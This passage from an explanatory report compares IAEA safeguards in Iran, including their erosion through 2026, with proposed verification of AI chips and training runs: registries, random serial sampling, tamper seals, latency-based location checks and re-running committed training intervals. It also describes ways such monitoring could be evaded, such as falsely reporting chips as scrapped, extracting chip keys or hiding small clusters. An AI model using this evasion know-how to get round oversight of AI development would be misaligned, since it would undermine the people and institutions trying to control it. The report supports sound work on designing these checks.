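| Uranium concentrate | The state reports the capacity and output of its mines and mills | Inspectors monitor all concentrate until it reaches the conversion plant | 25 years |
| Centrifuge parts | The state reports where companies make them and on what scale | Inspectors count the parts and monitor the machines that make them | 20 years |
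| Enrichment plants | Routine and unannounced inspections | Daily access on request | 15 years |
| Suspected secret sites | Access on 24 hours' notice, with no final deadline if the state objects | Access within 24 days of the request | 15 years |

The negotiators chose to track two centrifuge parts, rotor tubes and bellows. The rotor tube is the cylinder that spins, and every centrifuge needs at least one. Bellows are flexible joints that connect the sections of longer rotors. Both parts are hard to make, and few other industries need them. Iran gave the agency a list of all its rotor tubes and bellows, and inspectors numbered and counted them. Inspectors also used seals and cameras to monitor the machines that shaped the tubes.

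The 24-day limit had three stages. Iran and the agency had 14 days to agree on access. A commission of the deal's eight parties then had seven days to decide what Iran should do, by a majority of five if necessary, and Iran had three days to comply. No single government could block the request, unlike in the Security Council.

Critics objected that 24 days was long enough to clean up a site. Later evidence suggests that this is difficult where uranium has been handled. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, inspectors who sampled three undeclared sites in 2019 and 2020 found traces of nuclear work that Iran had abandoned in the early 2000s. The objection is stronger for work that uses no uranium, such as assembling centrifuges, because it may leave nothing for a swipe sample to detect.

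The monitoring was fairly cheap. In September 2025 the IAEA (2025) put the yearly cost of applying the Additional Protocol and checking the deal's commitments at €10.4 million, of which voluntary contributions covered €4.6 million.

### How the checks worked together

A secret enrichment plant has to get its uranium and centrifuges from somewhere. Making one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium takes at least 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium, even if the tails contain no uranium-235.

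Under the deal, Iran could hardly obtain uranium or centrifuges secretly without causing a discrepancy. If someone removed uranium concentrate from a mill, less would reach the conversion plant at Isfahan than inspectors expected. Uranium removed later in the cycle would show up as a loss in the ordinary material accounts if the amount exceeded measurement error. Centrifuge rotor tubes are whole, numbered objects, so inspectors could expect their count to match the records exactly. Iran might have tried to buy uranium or centrifuges abroad, but for ten years the deal also required the other parties' approval for imports of nuclear equipment.

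To build a secret plant, Iran would therefore have had to get past at least two kinds of check. One involved simple counting, by which inspectors could notice that something was missing from the places they already knew. They could do this without finding the plant itself, the hardest part of looking for undeclared activities.

These extra checks gave strong protection as long as they failed separately. A broken camera at a workshop, for example, did not affect the records at a mill. But Iran had accepted the checks in one political bargain and could end them together.

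### The cameras that nobody could watch

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was carrying out its commitments. A year later Iran began exceeding the limits on enrichment but left the monitoring in place. In November 2020, attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading Iranian nuclear scientist. Iran's parliament responded with a law ordering the government to end the additional inspections unless sanctions were lifted. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, the newer Code 3.1 and the deal's monitoring terms.

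The agency negotiated a stopgap. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) describes how Iran agreed to keep the cameras and other equipment running but hand over the data only at an unspecified later date. The aim was to preserve continuity of knowledge. If Iran released the recordings, inspectors could use them to work out how many rotor tubes the workshops had made. The arrangement expired on 24 June 2021, after a single extension.

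On 23 June 2021, an attack that Iran blamed on Israel destroyed one of the International Atomic Energy Agency's four cameras at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj and badly damaged another. When Iran later showed inspectors the remains, the recording from the destroyed camera was missing, leaving a gap in the agency's surveillance record.

In June 2022 the IAEA's Board criticised Iran for failing to explain the uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras. The agency reinstalled some at workshops in Isfahan in 2023, but Iran kept those recordings as well. Inspectors still visited Natanz and Fordow often under the ordinary safeguards agreement, so they could count the centrifuges in the halls but not any that had gone elsewhere.

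### Why the gap is permanent

Suppose inspectors know that a country has 10,000 rotor tubes on the day the cameras stop. A year later they return and count 13,000, which matches the operator's records of 3,000 made since then. But if the workshops could have made 5,000 in that year, another 2,000 could exist elsewhere, and counting the 13,000 more carefully would not show whether they do.

Inspectors could look for indirect evidence, such as workshop logs, scrap, and purchases of carbon fibre and special steel. Most of this evidence would come from the operator, and it would give a range rather than an exact figure. Former employees or foreign intelligence might help, but their reliability would be hard to judge.

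A gap in the records of enriched uranium is easier to repair, at least in principle. Inspectors know roughly how much uranium there was before the gap and can compare that with what they measure now. They can also use the plant's material balance to check what it did in between.

The IAEA made the same distinction in a September 2025 report, analysed by the Institute for Science and International Security (2025). The agency called for urgent action on its lost knowledge of enriched uranium, but said it would not be able to restore the continuity of knowledge it had lost about centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium concentrate. As with the rotor tubes, it has no independent record of how much concentrate Iran's mills produced after February 2021.

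### The strikes of 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several sites. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) notes that this was the first such finding against Iran in nearly two decades. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June.

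The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. UN News (2025) reports that Iran's parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the agency, and the president signed the law on 2 July.

The attacks affected seven plants that had held nuclear material. They also hit centrifuge workshops, including one in Isfahan that inspectors had monitored with cameras under the 2015 deal, according to the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (2)* (2025). The bombing probably made the gap in the centrifuge records even harder to investigate, because it may have destroyed tools, stocks and documents that inspectors could have used to estimate past production.

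In late August 2025 inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power station. On 9 September the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections at all declared plants, including the bombed ones. World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation* reports that the agreement left the legal obligations unchanged but let Iran follow its own new procedures for approving access. By 19 November, inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones.

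Meanwhile, Britain, France and Germany brought back the old UN sanctions on Iran through a procedure known as snapback, which they started on 28 August 2025. The sanctions returned a month later. The UN Security Council had created the procedure when it endorsed the nuclear deal in July 2015. It allowed any party to the deal to restore the sanctions, and no permanent member could veto this. The power was due to expire with the rest of the resolution in October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption. According to the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, the six restored resolutions again require Iran to suspend enrichment. Iran rejects the procedure as invalid.

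On 8 September 2025, FDD, a Washington research group that had opposed the deal, published comments warning the Europeans not to give up snapback for partial concessions (FDD 2025). The counterargument is that sanctions gave Iran one more reason to refuse access. On 20 November 2025, when the Board demanded detailed information on the uranium and centrifuges, Iran declared the Cairo agreement dead. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iran had taken no steps to implement the agreement, according to an agency report eight days earlier.

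### What inspectors could see in 2026

In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. It asked to check the material, and Iran refused. The agency also offered to review the design of the Isfahan plant that Iran had not declared until June 2025, starting with documents at an office in Tehran before any site visit, but Iran did not provide them. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped once more.

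The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) gives the last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium stock, as of 13 June 2025. Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of this and calculated the rest from operating records. Iran also had 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels as uranium hexafluoride, and 834.4 kg in other forms.

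The 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. For every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, a plant has to remove about 992 atoms of uranium-238 to reach weapon grade, and by 60 per cent it has removed all but about 4 of them. Even if inspectors could restore the upstream checks, those checks would be less effective, because a secret plant that started with this material would need no mine and far fewer centrifuges.

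Those centrifuges are the other unknown. According to Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the Iranian government, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran had installed about 22,000 centrifuges by the time of the 2025 strikes, including about 14,700 of advanced types. The estimate covers machines in declared plants, many of which the bombing probably destroyed, but not any that Iran made after February 2021 and kept in storage.

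On 13 November 2026 the agency reported to its members again:

- Inspectors had visited Bushehr twice in the previous three months and had seen no other declared plant, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026).
- The agency still could not verify the stock of enriched uranium or say where it was. It could not conclude that nobody had diverted any.
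- It did not know the exact location of the Isfahan plant that Iran had declared in June 2025, or whether it contained nuclear material, as CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports.

By the date of this report, the agency had not checked Iran's highly enriched uranium for 17 months, although it aims to detect any diversion of such material within one month. Commercial satellite images can show traffic at a tunnel and damage to a roof, but not what is in a cylinder underground.

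Even with full access, inspectors might not be able to account for all the material. If they found 400 kg of the 440.9 kg, the missing 40.9 kg would contain almost exactly one significant quantity. Iran could say that the missing material was under the rubble or had leaked when a bomb hit a cylinder. That might be true, but inspectors would have to dig through a contaminated, collapsed plant to find out.

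### The argument over access under attack

Iran and the IAEA had not reached a new inspection agreement by the end of November 2026. In his November report, Grossi asked for gradual steps towards normal inspections, but Iran ruled out regular monitoring under present circumstances. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections of threatened sites while it refused to condemn the attacks on them (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

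Iran has also accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel. The public record does not establish this, and both countries have their own intelligence services. But Iran's underlying worry is reasonable, because an inspection report that gives the location of the enriched uranium could also help someone plan an attack. Iran had allowed the agency's cameras into the Isfahan workshop, which Israel later bombed.

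This is a better reason for some delay and some limits on what the agency publishes than for a nearly complete shutdown. The agreement requires Iran to report promptly on what happened to the material, and Iran could have sent that report without letting inspectors in. Iran has also kept inspectors out of undamaged plants that they visited in late 2025. The IAEA holds that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

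In September 2026 the Board voted, over Chinese and Russian objections, to report the 2025 finding to the Security Council, according to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*. Before the vote, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, criticised the Board for repeatedly putting off its duty to make this report. By the end of November, the referral had not got inspectors into the bombed sites.

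### Broken politics or weak terms

Supporters of the deal argue that inspection worked until political decisions ended it. Inspectors measured Iran's rising enrichment as it happened, and the agency published the figures every few months. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* emphasises that the agency, in its assessment of 31 May 2025, found clear safeguards violations but no evidence of a current secret programme. Shortly before the strikes, the agency also confirmed that all of Iran's enrichment was under safeguards.

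That is good evidence about the plants the agency knew of, but weaker evidence about the rest of the country, because by then inspectors had been without the Additional Protocol and the workshop records for more than four years. Within two weeks of that assessment, Iran declared another enrichment plant, which inspectors had never seen.

Critics argue that the terms were too weak from the start because they were temporary. In 2015 the Bipartisan Policy Center, an American think tank, pointed out that some limits on centrifuge research would last only eight years, although the deal's April outline had promised at least ten. Iran could therefore have kept its engineers at work and expanded legally later. The time limit on snapback also made it harder to test whether the Cairo agreement would work, because in September 2025 the Europeans had only weeks left to use it.

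Iran withdrew the monitoring rights in the table about five years after the deal took effect, when even the shortest had about ten years left. The expiry dates were therefore a smaller weakness than Iran's ability to take the rights back whenever it chose. The deal's text describes the parties' commitments as "voluntary measures". Iran had promised to seek ratification of the Additional Protocol by October 2023. Ratification would have made the Protocol binding, but the deal broke down before then.

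Inspectors' binding rights lasted longer than the voluntary measures. Iran dropped the voluntary measures in February 2021 but kept admitting inspectors to its enrichment plants under its comprehensive safeguards agreement, in force since 1974. Inspectors visited almost daily until the bombing began in June 2025.

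## Accounting for AI chips from factory to data centre

Inspectors in Iran could keep an exact count of centrifuge rotor tubes because each tube was a whole, numbered object. AI chips are also whole, numbered objects, so they can be counted the same way. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Companies train large AI models by running thousands of these chips together for weeks or months. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known ones.

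Many proposals for limiting AI training start with an inventory of the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why governments might prefer to regulate compute instead of data or algorithms. Large training runs need physical sites and a lot of electricity, sellers can refuse to supply advanced chips, and a rule can specify an amount of computation.

### From lithography machine to data centre

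Chipmaking depends on lithography machines, which use ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on discs of silicon called wafers. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced type. Fabrication plants use these machines to make dozens of large processors on each wafer. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation, according to Ansari, and TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States dominated the most advanced production.

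Other plants make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Packaging plants join the processor and memory on one base. Server makers then install the finished accelerators, often eight to a machine, and data centre operators connect the servers through fast networks.

| Stage | What a government could declare | Closest nuclear equivalent |
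|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Each machine, its owner and its location | Centrifuge manufacture |
| Fabrication | Wafers started, working processors and rejects | The powder and pellet end of a fuel fabrication plant |
| High-bandwidth memory | Stacks made and sold | Heavy water, an essential supply that is not itself fuel |
| Packaging | Each finished accelerator, with a serial number | The assembly end of a fuel fabrication plant |
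| Servers | The accelerators in each server, and its buyer | Shipments of fresh fuel |
| Data centre | Servers on site, arrivals, removals and failures | A reactor and its fuel store |

Fabrication is the stage most like a bulk facility, because many processors on a wafer do not work and the share varies. Suppose a plant processes 10,000 wafers with 60 processors on each. If inspectors know the working share only to within 2 percentage points, their count of working processors could be off by up to 12,000. But rejected processors, unlike plutonium stuck in a pipe, can be counted one by one. Inspectors could in principle remove the uncertainty by counting them and checking the plant's test records.

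After packaging, inspectors can use ordinary item accounting. They can also compare quantities between production stages. If each accelerator needs six memory stacks, 600,000 stacks delivered to a packaging plant should produce about 100,000 accelerators, minus whatever the plant can show it spoiled or still has in stock.

The comparison with the fuel cycle is weaker in other ways. Spent fuel needs reprocessing before anyone can use its plutonium, but an accelerator is ready as soon as someone puts it in a server and connects it. Chips also give off no radiation and leave no dust that inspectors could detect with swipe samples years later. Inspectors would therefore depend much more on records and on identifying individual chips.

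### Registries and inventory reports

The most detailed plan for chip accounting comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that thinks powerful AI built under current conditions would probably kill everyone. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that the likely cheats are governments with large resources. They propose locating the chips at a starting date, through declarations and inspections or by watching the fabrication plants, and then keeping them under observation.

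Inspectors would mainly track chips instead of searching for data centres, because developers can spread a training run over several sites, secret sites may be hard to find, and few companies make the chips. They could start almost immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Alternatively, chips could report their own location, which would require fewer visits but better security than today's chips have.

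Either way, someone has to keep a list of the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry and a chain of custody that follows each chip from the factory to its user. Ansari notes that the proposed system would record serial numbers on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose entries are very hard to change. As with the mailbox at enrichment plants, an owner could not easily rewrite an old entry, but inspectors would still have to check whether it was true.

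The registry would use the same calculation as nuclear material accountancy, with chips in place of kilograms. If a data centre starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000, sends away 5,000 and scraps 3,000 that have failed, it should have 112,000. If inspectors count 111,000, measurement error cannot explain the difference, so either 1,000 chips are missing or the records are wrong.

The least reliable number in this example is the count of 3,000 scrapped chips, which correspond to waste in a reprocessing plant's accounts. An owner could remove a working chip from the accounts by falsely reporting that it had failed. The simplest remedy would be to require owners to keep failed chips until an inspector has seen them.

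Inspectors also need to confirm each chip's identity, and a printed serial number is weak proof. Ansari discusses physical unclonable functions, which identify a chip by tiny manufacturing differences, but says their security and feasibility need more research. The IAEA had a similar problem identifying uranium hexafluoride cylinders.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, goes through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looks for an AI equivalent of each. She discusses three in detail:

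- The agency's database of news, scientific papers and other public information could have an AI version that also covers shipments of hardware. She rates this as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission.
- States sometimes volunteer trade data that they don't have to report, and AI companies could similarly publish more about their compute use. She gives this a medium rating, because it depends on the companies' goodwill.
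- The itemised list of nuclear material at a plant would become a "Hardware Inventory Report", a confidential list of a data centre's chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. She rates this low.

The inventory report's low rating reflects Krawec's objection that no international body has the power to demand such a report. Ansari classes physical inspection as deployable now, but this need not conflict with the low rating, because Ansari is mostly rating the technology. The IAEA was in a similar position in its first years, when counting fuel assemblies was easy but governments had not yet agreed on the rules.

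### Finding a gap with 300 checks

Inspectors would not need to look at every chip. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them, or 1 per cent, are missing. If an inspector picks a serial number at random from the declaration and asks to see that chip, there is a 99 per cent chance that it is there. The chance that 300 chips chosen this way are all there is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the inspector has about a 95 per cent chance of discovering that at least one is missing.

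A single gap in the chip records might be a clerical error, but it would give inspectors a reason to count every chip. At a large reprocessing plant, by contrast, taking more samples cannot remove a systematic measurement error.

The result holds only if the inspector chooses each chip independently. If the missing chips left in whole servers of eight, an inspector who saved time by checking every chip in 38 servers would cover 304 chips but have only about a 32 per cent chance of finding a gap. The owner also must not know in advance which chips will be checked, for the same reason that unannounced visits work better at enrichment plants.

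The third condition is that the share of missing chips is large enough. If only 100 of the 100,000 were missing, 300 checks would find a gap about 26 per cent of the time, and inspectors would need roughly 3,000 checks to reach 95 per cent. They would also need about 3,000 to notice 1,000 missing chips in a fleet of a million. If the number of missing chips that matters stays the same, inspectors will need more checks as the industry grows. This is a problem of staff and money, which is easier to solve than the measurement problem at Rokkasho.

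Sampling serial numbers tests only whether the declaration is correct. It cannot reveal that an unregistered chip is missing, however large the sample.

### How much computing is too much

An inspection system for chips needs something like the IAEA's significant quantity, a threshold for how large a loss matters. Proposals usually derive this threshold from FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but Ansari points out that regulators rely on the companies' own figures.

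*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from MIRI with much lower limits. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Companies have already released models above the 10²⁴ limit, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

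The 1,000 missing chips from the sampling example could break this ban. Suppose each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and training keeps it busy at 40 per cent of that speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so:

**1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

That is three times the proposed limit and about three-quarters of the compute for DeepSeek-R1. The chips would reach the limit after 29 days. An annual inventory would be far too slow to prevent this, even if it always found that chips were missing. By coincidence, the IAEA also has about a month to detect a loss of separated plutonium.

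Unlike plutonium, missing chips can be reused. Eight kilograms of plutonium is still 8 kg a year later, and a state that puts it in a bomb has used it up. A missing chip keeps producing compute for as long as it works and has power, so the 1,000 chips can start another run after 90 days.

A significant quantity of chips therefore has to include a length of time as well as a number of chips. On the same assumptions, about 80 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. To have a 95 per cent chance of noticing 80 missing chips among 100,000, inspectors would need about 3,700 random checks. Getting the chips back would stop further training, but the owner could already have copied the trained model.

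The draft treaty bans anyone from keeping more than 16 "H100-equivalents" outside monitored sites. This unit puts different kinds of hardware on one scale, as the effective kilogram did for nuclear materials in the 1965 rules. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about five years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the rule protects that limit well. But they would pass the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, so inspectors could not rely on the chip limit to enforce that threshold.

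These limits are strict partly because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, but stricter limits are also harder to verify. With a ban at 10²⁶ FLOP, a cheat would need about 8,000 chips for a year instead of 80, and inspectors would be much more likely to notice. Scher and colleagues would answer that a higher limit does not help if dangerous systems appear below it.

Better algorithms make the problem harder every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to look for 27 missing chips next year instead of 80, and nine the year after. This is one reason the draft also restricts research on AI algorithms, though that would be far more intrusive than counting hardware. The IAEA has not faced a similar problem, because the amount of plutonium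 needed for a bomb does not fall at that rate.

### Seals and location checks

Between inventories, inspectors would need continuity of knowledge about the chips, as they do for nuclear material. Scher and Thiergart would use cameras mainly to check that declared chips stay in the building. Seals on server cabinets could help, but probably less than on a reactor core, because data centre staff have to open cabinets to replace failed parts.

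Engineers could also build the seal into the chip. One design Ansari reviews puts the chip and a second, supervising processor in an enclosure that erases its secret keys if someone breaks in. A state with specialised laboratories might defeat such protection on a few chips, but Ansari thinks it could not afford to do so on thousands, and worries more about someone inserting a weakness at the factory. Ansari therefore recommends the IAEA's standard, under which tampering has to leave evidence but need not be impossible.

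Location checks would let inspectors follow chips without visiting them. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a private key, a secret number stored inside the chip, and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300,000 km a second. If the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.002 ÷ 2 = 300 km from the server. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer.

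A chip that replied to a server in Singapore in 2 milliseconds therefore could not be in China, though it could be in neighbouring Malaysia. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough for a worldwide system and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

The method works only if the key stays secret, because another device could use an extracted key to answer in the chip's place. MIRI's *Summary* of the mechanisms report, published in March 2026, warns that today's chips were not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker. Scher and colleagues add that owners could decline to install the necessary software. A chip that stops answering may also be broken, switched off or somewhere else, so someone has to check in person, as they would after a camera failure.

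Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool already estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 the company said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, and that Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery but has not disclosed its procedures or any penalties.

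| Measure | Ansari's rating, April 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inventory | Deployable now | US export inspections, and checks planned by Nvidia; no international inspectors |
| Chip registry | Near-term | No international registry |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Nvidia's tool, on more than 100,000 chips |
| Location checks with strong tamper resistance | Needs research | No known use |
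| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | No known use |

Nvidia's tool shows that software location checks work at scale when customers cooperate. It is weaker evidence that they would work under a treaty, because the company selling the chips is also checking its customers. In the 1950s, American officials raised a similar objection to letting EURATOM inspect itself.

### Smuggled chips and chips already sold

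The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and there is now strong evidence that people get around the rules. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes him as saying that the chips reached China "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". A chain of custody would help because Nvidia knows a chip's first buyer but not necessarily the third.

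Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation, after attempts to inspect some shipments failed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips. The Justice Department is also investigating. A seller that is refused an inspection can stop further deliveries, which the IAEA could not do in North Korea, but this does not affect chips that have already arrived.

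In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, and in November 2025 it charged three others over a route through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. No court has yet tested these accusations. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites a senator's office for reports of at least eight smuggling networks, each with deals worth more than $100 million.

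At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, $100 million would buy about 3,200 chips. Smugglers probably pay more and so get fewer, but even half that number is well above the 1,000 chips in the sampling example.

Ansari quotes another researcher's view that, by most assessments, diversion is relatively small. That is compatible with the diversion of a few tens of thousands of chips, which may be a small share of the world's supply. The share is a reasonable measure for export controls meant to keep one country behind another, but the absolute number matters more for a treaty that bans any large training run.

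In their draft, Scher and colleagues make the same argument about chips that companies sold before any registry existed. They argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total. This is their reply to the common objection that governments could register only newer chips and let the old ones wear out, because the newer ones will soon provide most of the world's compute. They also reject voluntary registration, since the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some chips.

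Their alternative is a search that combines supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, inspections and whistleblowers. It would resemble the IAEA's work in South Africa, where inspectors compared the declared stock with what the plants should have produced. Chipmakers' production and sales records could give a fairly reliable count of the chips, whereas inspectors have no such count for Iran's rotor tubes. The main uncertainty would be where the chips are.

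If the records showed five million chips, finding 98 per cent of them would still leave 100,000 missing. Many of those would be broken or scattered in small groups, but a group of 80 working chips would be enough to break the draft treaty's ban within a year.

A registry that depended on American companies would also miss a growing supply of Chinese chips. The Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman who opposes new export controls. Ansari warns that hardware rules depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, which may not last. Chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop meters that count operations, and another four years for enough chips with meters to reach users.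 By then, more of the world's chips may come from manufacturers that never agreed to install the meters.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to making some form of chip tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require checks on whether exported AI chips have reached forbidden destinations. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that any had, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

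The first version of the Chip Security Act, from May 2025, would have required location verification within 180 days of becoming law (TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's version of March 2026 allows a year and is less specific. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that the Commerce Department could choose among several kinds of security mechanism, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". She objects that the text does not require these audits to be random or at short notice. Rehman says she has no legal training, but the history of enrichment inspections supports her objection.

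The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's own tool. MIT Technology Review also reported, according to Newsroom America, that Nvidia privately told one of the bill's sponsors that tracking was technically feasible. The association's claim is more plausible if it means tracking that a determined smuggler could not defeat.

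By November 2026 the Senate had added the bill and two other measures on chip exports to its version of the annual defence act (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)). One of those two measures, the Match Act, deals with the top of the supply chain. It would restrict sales to China of lithography and etching machines, including some older types, and press American allies to do the same within 150 days (Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026)).

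On 3 December the negotiators got the approval of the last senator they needed to include all three in the final text (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). None was yet law, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

Under the March wording, the tracking rule would apply to chip exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States, chips already installed abroad that stay in place, or chips that China makes for itself. The item-specific nuclear agreements of the 1960s had a similar gap, since they covered a supplier's exports but gave inspectors no rights over what the buyer built at home.

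## Checking how AI chips are used and finding undeclared data centres

A chip registry could show that 100,000 chips are in the right building, but not what they are being used for. They might be running an existing model for customers (inference), training an approved model, or training one that an agreement forbids. An enrichment plant can also be put to permitted or forbidden use, but its operator has to change some piping to make weapon-grade uranium. In a data centre, a user can switch to forbidden work by typing a command, possibly from another country. Counting chips also doesn't show who is using them, because they can be rented without being moved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing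 power.

In July 2025 two groups published long reports on how governments could check what AI chips are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), draws on existing research and 18 interviews with specialists. RAND, an American research institute, issued it as a working paper before formal peer review. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to spread training over many data centres with little loss of efficiency. The reports' similar conclusions are weaker confirmation than they seem, because the two share an author, Miles Brundage, and each group drew on advice or work from people connected to the other.

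### Four claims to check

Baker and colleagues started from a framework that the IAEA uses and divided the task into four claims:

- The declared work took place as described.
- The declared work follows the rules.
- The known chips did no other large job.
- Nobody has a large group of unknown chips.

A cheater will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching a false description of a training run but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, a cheater would hide a data centre, and the whole system would have only about a 20 per cent chance of catching them.

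The RAND scheme covers only jobs that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Most of its methods would miss a group of 80 chips, which could break the limit in MIRI's draft treaty within a year.

### Re-running samples of the work

To check that a company trained the model it declared, inspectors could repeat parts of the training. Put together from the two reports, the procedure would run roughly as follows:

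1. The company saves the model at regular intervals during training, along with the code and data. For each saved file it gives inspectors a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string that does not reveal the contents but no longer matches if anyone changes them.
2. After the run, inspectors choose some intervals at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust loads the saved model from the start of an interval, repeats the training, and compares the result with the next saved model.
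4. The same computer checks whether the model, data and code follow the rules, for instance by running safety tests.

The commitments serve the same purpose as the mailbox at an enrichment plant, because the company has to finalize its account before it learns which parts inspectors will check.

Suppose a company divides a run into 10,000 intervals and 3 per cent of them are false. If inspectors repeat 100 intervals chosen at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false interval, and they need only 1 per cent of the original run's computing.

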